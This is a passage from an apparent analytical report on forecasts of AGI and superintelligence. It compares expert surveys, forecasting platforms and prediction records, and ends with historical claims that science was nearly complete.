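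Somebody would also have to choose the important questions, and patients would choose different ones from physicists. In 2005 the journal *Science* marked its 125th anniversary with a list of 125 big questions. If an independent panel drew up a similar list at the start of 2028, anyone could test the claim by counting how many of the questions had answers at the end of 2029. But the list would leave out questions that nobody had thought of, which Toby Ord considers the most important ones in mathematics.

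The panel would also need a rule for what counts as an answer. Noahpinion predicts that AI will find patterns in nature that are useful but too complex for any person to understand. Manyika cites the physicist Max Tegmark's view that a model is a tool for engineering, not physics, if it predicts planetary orbits with 99.9% accuracy but cannot derive Kepler's laws.

The superintelligence could write the list itself, but its choices would depend on the goals its developers gave it, and people who disagreed with those goals would have no reason to accept the list. Any list that included the question of how to extend human life by decades would still be unfinished at the end of 2029, because nobody could have tested an answer for long enough.

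## What expert surveys and forecasting platforms say

Most experts surveyed about AI would not expect a superintelligence to start work in 2028. In the most detailed recent survey, the typical expert did not expect even a weaker milestone until around 2050. But these experts answered in spring 2026, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and METR reported on Anthropic. Small changes in a question's wording can also move the typical answer by decades.

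### The LEAP panel's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in the AI industry. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, answer the same questions.

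The panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that would outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as a person. This standard is easier to meet than the one for Top-Expert-Dominating AI in one way, because the best 10% of professionals could still outperform the system.

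The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 from 25% to 20% (0.80 × 0.25) and moves the overall median to about 2057. If the chance of AGI by 2039 is spread evenly over the years until then, the chance by the end of 2029 is about 5%. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers, but both probabilities are far below the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

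LEAP's experts, unlike the AI Futures Project, had to allow for a deliberate slowdown, but this explains little of the gap. Even if they thought there was a 50% chance of a slowdown that would rule out AGI by 2030, their 5% forecast would rise to only 10% if there were no slowdown.

The panel was also cautious about time horizons. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies doubling about every seven months, but eight hours only by 2030. After 2026, the doubling time would have to exceed two years for both forecasts to come true. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

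Three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Counting from that model's release in April, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every seven. Some experts may have doubted that METR would have enough hard tasks to measure a horizon that long. Otherwise, they must have expected the trend to slow sharply, though it had recently been speeding up.

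The same wave included a question, repeated from summer 2025, about how important AI will be by 2040. Answers use a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In spring 2026 the experts gave level 10 an 11% chance. Superintelligence would plausibly belong at that level, so this is probably the closest question in the wave to one about superintelligence.

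### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

The institute has also asked people to compare 2030 with three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still mainly a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can run semi-autonomous research laboratories, complete coding tasks that would take a person five days, and write high-quality novels. In the rapid one, it outperforms every software engineer, runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, and invents game-changing technologies on its own. Robots also do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people.

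Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and colleagues surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about these scenarios. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance of best matching the world in 2030 and the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

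The economists' average chance of superintelligence by 2030 should be no higher than the 14% they gave the rapid scenario. Respondents had to choose the closest of three scenarios, and a world with superintelligence would presumably count as rapid. Their chance of superintelligence is probably lower than 14%, because much weaker AI could also match the rapid scenario best.

Economists gave a 61% combined chance of moderate or rapid progress, AI specialists 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%. The similarity is less impressive than it looks, because someone with no opinion who split the probability equally between the three scenarios would give 67%.

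Economists did not expect even the rapid scenario to transform economic growth. Their median forecast for long-run annual growth in that scenario was 3.5%, compared with 2.5% when they assumed no particular scenario. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Those who expected less growth cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, these reasons concern the effects of powerful AI more than when it arrives.

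LEAP asked experts to forecast what share of its panel would choose each scenario for AI progress at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives figures of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario. Read that way, they make the experts seem more optimistic than the economists.

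The difference matters because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23%, expecting that share of colleagues to call it rapid. Another expert could give the same answer because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid". Critics pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. The 23% therefore cannot be compared directly with the economists' 14%.

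### What AI researchers say

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned published AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its best-known survey, from 2023, in which 2,778 researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those two points gives about 15% by 2030.

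AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers invited researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and analysed 1,580 responses. The survey gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, so most of the change came after ChatGPT appeared.

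This milestone is hard to compare with superintelligence. It requires machines to do physical work and to be cheaper than people, so an AI confined to a data centre could outperform every scientist without meeting it. Machines that do everything slightly better than human workers would also meet it, even if they were not much better than the best humans.

A newer poll gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, after AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training, at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five.

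By those answers, nearly half of the researchers expect AGI by October 2028 and about two-thirds by October 2031. Yet 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the researchers must therefore be in both of the last two groups, and so expect such a breakthrough within five years or think it has already happened.

They were more cautious about superintelligence, which the poll defined as AI considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. 5.9% thought it already existed, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% in more than 25. With a sample of only 103 people, any of these figures could be off by several percentage points by chance, even if the sample was typical of AI researchers.

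### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus, the forecasting website behind the Metaculus Cup, asks its users when somebody will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system must pass four tests:

- Pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it, using text, images and sound.
- Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment.
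- Average at least 90% on a broad multiple-choice exam, with no subject below 75%.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems at the first attempt.

The latest dated Metaculus forecast found for this report is from December 2024, when 80,000 Hours reported a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. That is too old to show what Metaculus users think now. The forecast date also depends heavily on the model car test, since the exam and the programming problems are easy for current AI. Passing all four tests wouldn't require a system to outperform any leading scientist, and an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could fail because it can't control a robot hand.

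Prediction markets let people bet on such events, and the price of a bet is a rough probability. Some AGI markets pay out if a company such as OpenAI announces that it has built AGI, so the price depends partly on the company's reasons for making or avoiding that announcement. Long bets also tie up money for years, and people who expect superintelligence to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, have little reason to bet on it. No current price has been found for a market with a clear definition of superintelligence by 2030.

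| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027; median 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Same survey | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Median 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Every task | Median 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Same survey | Every occupation | Median 2098 |
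| Metaculus | December 2024 | Users of the website | Four tests of general AI | Median 2031 |
| LEAP, Wave 1 | Summer 2025 | Experts | Share of the panel that will call progress by 2030 "rapid" | 23% |
| Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | 69 economists | Rapid scenario best matches 2030 | 14% |
| LEAP, Wave 8 | April to May 2026 | Experts | AGI that outranks 90% of professionals | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
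| LEAP, Wave 8 | April to May 2026 | Superforecasters | Same AGI | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
| LEAP, Wave 8 | April to May 2026 | Experts | AI as important by 2040 as the rise of humans | 11% |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AGI at the level of a well-educated person | 47% say it exists or will within two years |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | Same poll | Superintelligence | 6% say it exists |

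### Why similar questions get very different dates

The largest difference in the table is between the answers to two questions in the same survey. AI Impacts asked some researchers when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. In 2023 the median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

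The researchers expected full automation of occupations to come decades after machines can do every task, although the two milestones are logically almost equivalent. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. If anything, full automation of occupations should come first, because some tasks are not part of anybody's job.

The order of the questions may explain part of this. Before answering about all occupations, researchers had to think about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and about jobs that would be among the last to be automated. That probably reminded them of difficulties they would not think of when asked about "tasks" in general. They may also have considered whether patients would accept a robot surgeon, even though the question was only about what machines could do.

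In the 2024 survey, the gap between the "every task" date and the later date for occupations was still 56 years. That is about three times the change in the "every task" date since 2016, so how AI Impacts phrased its question has affected the forecasts more than eight years of progress in AI. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the task date has received far more coverage than the occupation date, and it combines the two into a single estimate to prevent selective reporting.

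*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also reports the 69-year gap, but misdescribes the earlier milestone as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey and is much easier to meet, so the gap looks like a reasonable difference between an easy milestone and a hard one.

The way a survey asks for a probability also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and others for the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. The second version has tended to produce later dates. A person who would answer "2045" to the first version might give only a 30% chance if asked about 2045 in the second.

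A long definition does not always prevent misunderstandings. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked about AI progress tripling in speed and carefully defined progress by the growth of effective compute. Some participants' written explanations still suggested that they had understood the question differently. LEAP's definition of AGI has a similar problem, because a footnote in the institute's report describes the milestone as beating top human performance, while the main definition requires beating only 90% of professionals.

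### How much weight the surveys deserve

In the latest AI Impacts survey, only 10% of the 19,874 invitations led to a response. The 2023 survey, reported in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), had a 15% response rate, and one reader objected that researchers who worry little about AI may not have opened it. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how sound the methods are.

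The missing answers could move the dates either way. People who find AI exciting or frightening may be more likely to reply, which would make the survey's dates too early. But staff at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so the survey probably includes too few of them. They see unreleased models, and many might give earlier dates.

AI researchers also have little practice at forecasting. They can understand how to train a neural network without knowing how to turn a vague expectation into a good probability, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting AGI. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view before they read the question.

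Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, but mostly about political and economic events within a year or so, and few of them work on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. In LEAP's eighth wave, however, they gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon. They had also raised their estimate of AI's importance since the previous summer by almost twice as much as the experts had. Superforecasters may therefore have adjusted more quickly to evidence that surprised them.

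Experts also disagree deeply, which medians don't show. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Murphy and colleagues find that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. So even when the median forecast for AGI is 2050, a sizeable minority may expect it within a few years.

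LEAP's eighth wave deserves the most weight of all these results. It uses a detailed definition, collects probabilities, and includes both AI experts and skilled forecasters. The AI Impacts surveys are much larger but measure opinions from 2024 or earlier. Cybernews has the newest opinions, but its sample is tiny and its definition of AGI is loose enough for nearly a quarter of respondents to think AGI already exists.

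### Questions about science

None of these surveys asks whether AI will reach the highest possible level of intelligence, or whether science will be complete by any date. The closest is probably LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, which 277 experts answered in August and September 2025. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, which is one famous problem rather than the whole of mathematics.

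A later wave suggests that the panel is far from expecting complete science. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes what respondents expect if AI advances rapidly. The benefits include a ten-year jump in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate. These would be enormous gains, but even the 150-year lifespans that Dario Amodei imagined would leave much of biology unexplained.

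In the economic study, the fifth of respondents with the highest forecasts for economic growth by 2030 often argued that AI would bring major scientific breakthroughs before then. They were predicting faster science rather than completed science, and they are a minority selected for their optimism about growth.

### Since METR's report on Anthropic

We found no survey of AI timelines taken after METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. But this appears to be the Cybernews poll, whose respondents answered a month before METR's assessment.

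Some individual forecasters have shifted toward earlier dates. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". It also reports that some people who once doubted such arguments have partly changed their minds. But most of the people it quotes belong to a small community that was already worried about AI, and even they usually think the most extreme dangers are a few years away rather than a few months.

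LEAP's experts would have to change their minds a great deal to agree with the early forecasts. A 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 means odds of 1 to 19, so to raise it to 50%, the evidence since May would have to be 19 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. AI's results in mathematics and METR's estimate might together be that strong for someone who believes that automated AI research leads quickly to general ability. Someone who expects AI to remain much better at tasks whose results can be checked than at other tasks would see little reason to change their forecast that much.

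The institute could measure the change by asking the same panel the same AGI question again. It has already repeated its question about AI's importance, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer over nine months.

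## How past forecasts turned out

AI forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In the 1950s and 1960s, several leading researchers expected human-level machines within about twenty years. In the past few years, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. People who doubt the 2030 dates usually cite the early forecasts, and people who believe them cite the recent ones. Scientists have also suggested several times that their own field was nearly finished, which is the closest precedent for the claim that science will be completed by 2030.

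### Early forecasts of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early forecasts in context, dates the sentence to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980, though writers often date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. Simon was describing what machines would be technically able to do, and he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. More than 45 years after the deadline, machines still can't do all the work that people can. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997.

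The evidence for the other famous example is less reliable. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, *Life*, 20 November 1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", which meant between 1973 and 1978. Minsky denied having said it. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky's better-documented forecasts were vaguer. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016), and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

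I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, kept revising his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, and in 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eleven years his date had moved about fifteen years later, so the wait he expected had grown from twenty years to about twenty-four. Daniel Kokotajlo also moved his dates later in 2025, but he moved them earlier again in 2026.

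Most researchers of the period were less optimistic. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer of fifty years was longer than respondents gave in almost all later surveys. The median date, 2022, was also too early, but by much less than Simon's.

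The reason for early researchers' optimism is more relevant to the 2030 forecasts than the dates they predicted. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, many of them believed that a program able to play great chess would capture the core of human thinking. The computer that eventually beat the world champion could do almost nothing else. Anyone who expects success in mathematics to carry over quickly to law and biology is making a similar assumption. That assumption is more reasonable now, because some of the models that solve hard mathematical problems are general-purpose systems, but the early researchers also thought they had good reasons for theirs.

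The early forecasts failed partly because they assumed that the methods of the day would be enough, and some people saw this problem at the time. Muehlhauser finds that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised the field's methods in 1965, was largely right and for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components share a function and no single part has an easily described job. That is a fair description of a modern neural network. Yann LeCun says that forecasts based on language models also assume that current methods will be enough.

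### Whether AI is always twenty years away

A common joke holds that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The best-known evidence for it comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a timeline. Stuart Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date for human-level AI, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecast covered only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used its date unchanged.

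Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 others (39%), and 15 failed predictions showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, as only 12 of 55 forecasts put its arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

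The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public dataset had no column for expertise. The pair had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached the forecast, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept that this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by who made them:

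| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The difference between the groups does not show that the AGI researchers knew more, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that this selection makes a group's median date about two decades earlier. It puts the further effect of using voluntary public statements instead of surveys at less than a decade. The forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the LEAP experts are also roughly two decades apart today. Selection could explain that whole gap, although the AI Futures Project may also have better evidence.

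The cluster is real but modest. If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next fifty years, 20% would have fallen in any ten-year window. Armstrong and Sotala found 34% in one such window. AI Impacts sees little evidence that a bias causes the cluster. The sample is also narrow. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the individual forecasts in a related collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Michie's whole survey counted as a single prediction.

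Even if the pattern is a sign of poor forecasting, it casts more doubt on the surveys than on the early dates. LEAP's median of 2050 was 24 years away when its experts answered, and the latest AI Impacts median of 2042 was about 18 years away. Kokotajlo's dates are a year or two away, so they can soon be checked.

### Forecasts since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the forecasts on the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known. AI achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%,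 and the experts 24.6%.

The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The forecasters underestimated progress in software but overestimated progress in physical equipment, which is a reason to be more sceptical of early dates for finished science than of early dates for superintelligence.

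Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is only weak support for using trends, because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. Accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with people's views about long-term risks, so a good record on benchmarks is limited evidence of good judgement about the more distant future.

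In October 2026 Todd scored a wider range of forecasts against what had happened in the previous 18 months. He used published survey answers and formal forecasts he had made as a member of the LEAP panel.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
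| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
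| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last miss is the largest. In December 2024 the typical AI researcher expected such a result to take about 29 years, but it took 21 months. Todd did little better, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

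Even the AI experts, who did better than the superforecasters and the public, expected slower progress than occurred. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. He says he underestimated progress partly because he was unsure whether the speed-up that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

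Some forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. The forecasters expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected a year later. Their forecasts were too low for a computer-use test (60%, against an actual 73%) and a hacking test (62%, against 82%). Asterisk's earlier *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from a survey of 352 AI scientists about six years after they answered, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Todd's claim that almost everyone was too slow is therefore true of his examples but too strong as a general rule.

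Nearly all the surprises also concern abilities that companies can easily measure. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Hanania similarly writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been correct, but that the predicted transformation of the world has not yet arrived. LEAP's experts have probably set their dates for some abilities too late, especially those that a computer can check. They aren't necessarily as wrong about when an AI will outperform nearly every professional at nearly everything.

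### How *AI 2027* is doing

Kokotajlo became known as a forecaster for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that it reads like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. This is better evidence of skill than a single correct date, because the scenario made many detailed claims. But many people write scenarios, and the scenarios that turn out right by luck attract attention later, so his record probably overstates his skill somewhat.

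His group graded its next scenario itself. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario, where 100% means on schedule. Averaged over categories, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group prefers the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew as expected.

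The scenario was furthest off on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The race between American companies was closer than in the scenario, where the leader was three to nine months ahead.

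The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* grades the predictions a second time and puts the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. This figure is not directly comparable with the first, because the second grading leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The update lists public attention to AI as the scenario's biggest error. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects, which had not happened. By the update's calculation, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace.

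This is a good record for such a specific scenario, and revenue has exceeded its forecast. Todd notes that it predicted annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. But the group has graded only the part in which people still do most of the research. The boldest prediction, that automated research leads to superintelligence within about a year, remains untested. Naam's data from OpenAI also suggest that AI's reliability on real work is below what the scenario predicted.

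### Company leaders and commercial interest

Company leaders have mostly erred the other way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of eleven, and only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. It counts four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
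- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

This record is weak evidence of what leaders usually predict, because the predictions that get the most attention are likely to be the most extreme. Altman's grade is also debatable, since Anthropic's coding agent already had annualized revenue of over $500 million by September 2025.

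In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which was clearly wrong. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* puts the actual figure at about 40%, and at only 20–25% for code that went into production. The forecast was closer for his own company, Anthropic, where Claude was writing over 80% of merged code by June 2026, about nine months after the six-month window ended.

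That fits Todd's rule of thumb that what AI leaders expect in six months tends to take six to 18 months. The rule comes from short forecasts and may not apply to longer ones. If it does, Musk's September 2026 forecast that AI will "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 could take until mid-2030 to come true, and his later date, the end of 2028, could slip to mid-2033.

Critics often attribute these early dates to commercial interest, since a product that is about to outperform every expert is easier to sell to customers and investors than one that might do so in twenty years. The direction of the leaders' errors fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that people who found AI companies are unusually optimistic about AI.

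Money cannot be the main reason for early dates in general. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 after a public dispute, forecasts earlier dates than Altman does. Companies can also have an incentive to play down their forecasts, since alarming ones invite regulation. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much its progress was accelerating. When Amodei made his forecast about code, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would bet against it but could not see how Anthropic stood to gain. It is sensible to give little weight to a date that rests only on a company leader's word, and to judge measurements, such as METR's, by how they were made.

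### Announcements that science was nearly finished

In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson spoke at the opening of a laboratory at the University of Chicago. He thought it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have been firmly established", and that physicists would make further progress mainly by applying them and measuring more precisely. He also said it was never safe to rule out new marvels. Physicists discovered X-rays the next year, radioactivity in 1896 and the electron in 1897. Quantum theory followed in 1900 and special relativity in 1905.

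Michelson had already helped produce some of the evidence against his own view. In 1887 he and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and relativity later explained why. A superintelligence in 1894 might have worked out relativity from such results, but it could hardly have deduced radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered when a uranium compound darkened a photographic plate in a drawer.

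In his 1980 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?*, Stephen Hawking discussed the possibility of a complete, unified theory of all physical interactions by the end of the century. He also suggested that computers might take over theoretical physics from physicists. His favoured candidate, a version of supergravity, lost most of its support within a few years. In 1998 he said he would bet at even odds on a complete theory within the next twenty years, but by 2002 he was suggesting that there might never be a final theory. No complete theory had been found by the end of the century or by 2018.

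The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that scientists had already made the greatest discoveries about nature, such as evolution, the structure of DNA, quantum mechanics and the Big Bang. He expected research to continue, but with diminishing returns and no revolutions on the same scale. He also expected some of the deepest questions to remain open because nobody could test the answers.

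Horgan's forecast has held up better than Michelson's or Hawking's. Physicists detected the Higgs boson in 2012 and gravitational waves in 2015, but theorists had predicted both decades earlier. Horgan also won a bet with the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would receive a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all forces by 2020. The best counterexample came in 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Almost nobody had expected this, and physicists still cannot explain it. Gene editing with CRISPR changed biology, but Horgan could count it as an application of what biologists already knew about DNA.

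Horgan's weaker claim, that discovery brings diminishing returns, has held up fairly well within established fields, where progress often takes more researchers than it used to. It is less secure for science as a whole, because new fields keep appearing. AI's results in 2026 also count against it, at least in mathematics, if a sudden supply of machine researchers can produce major results faster than the problems get harder. Neither version of his claim supports a completed science by 2030. Even if a field produces fewer great discoveries each decade, its last one may be centuries away.

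Minsky thought a final theory of the mind was possible. When asked how anyone could confirm it, he told Horgan that scientists could scan every neuron in a person's brain and watch for 1,000 years (*Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*). He may have been joking, but a superintelligence with the right theory would also need to check it.

Some claims of completeness have come true. In 1983 the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein announced that he and others had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Their list was right, although the proof had a large gap that two mathematicians filled in 2004. Mathematicians knew exactly what would count as a complete classification, but Michelson had no such test for physics because nobody in 1894 could list the phenomena that physicists had not yet observed.

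### Why the choice of comparison matters so much

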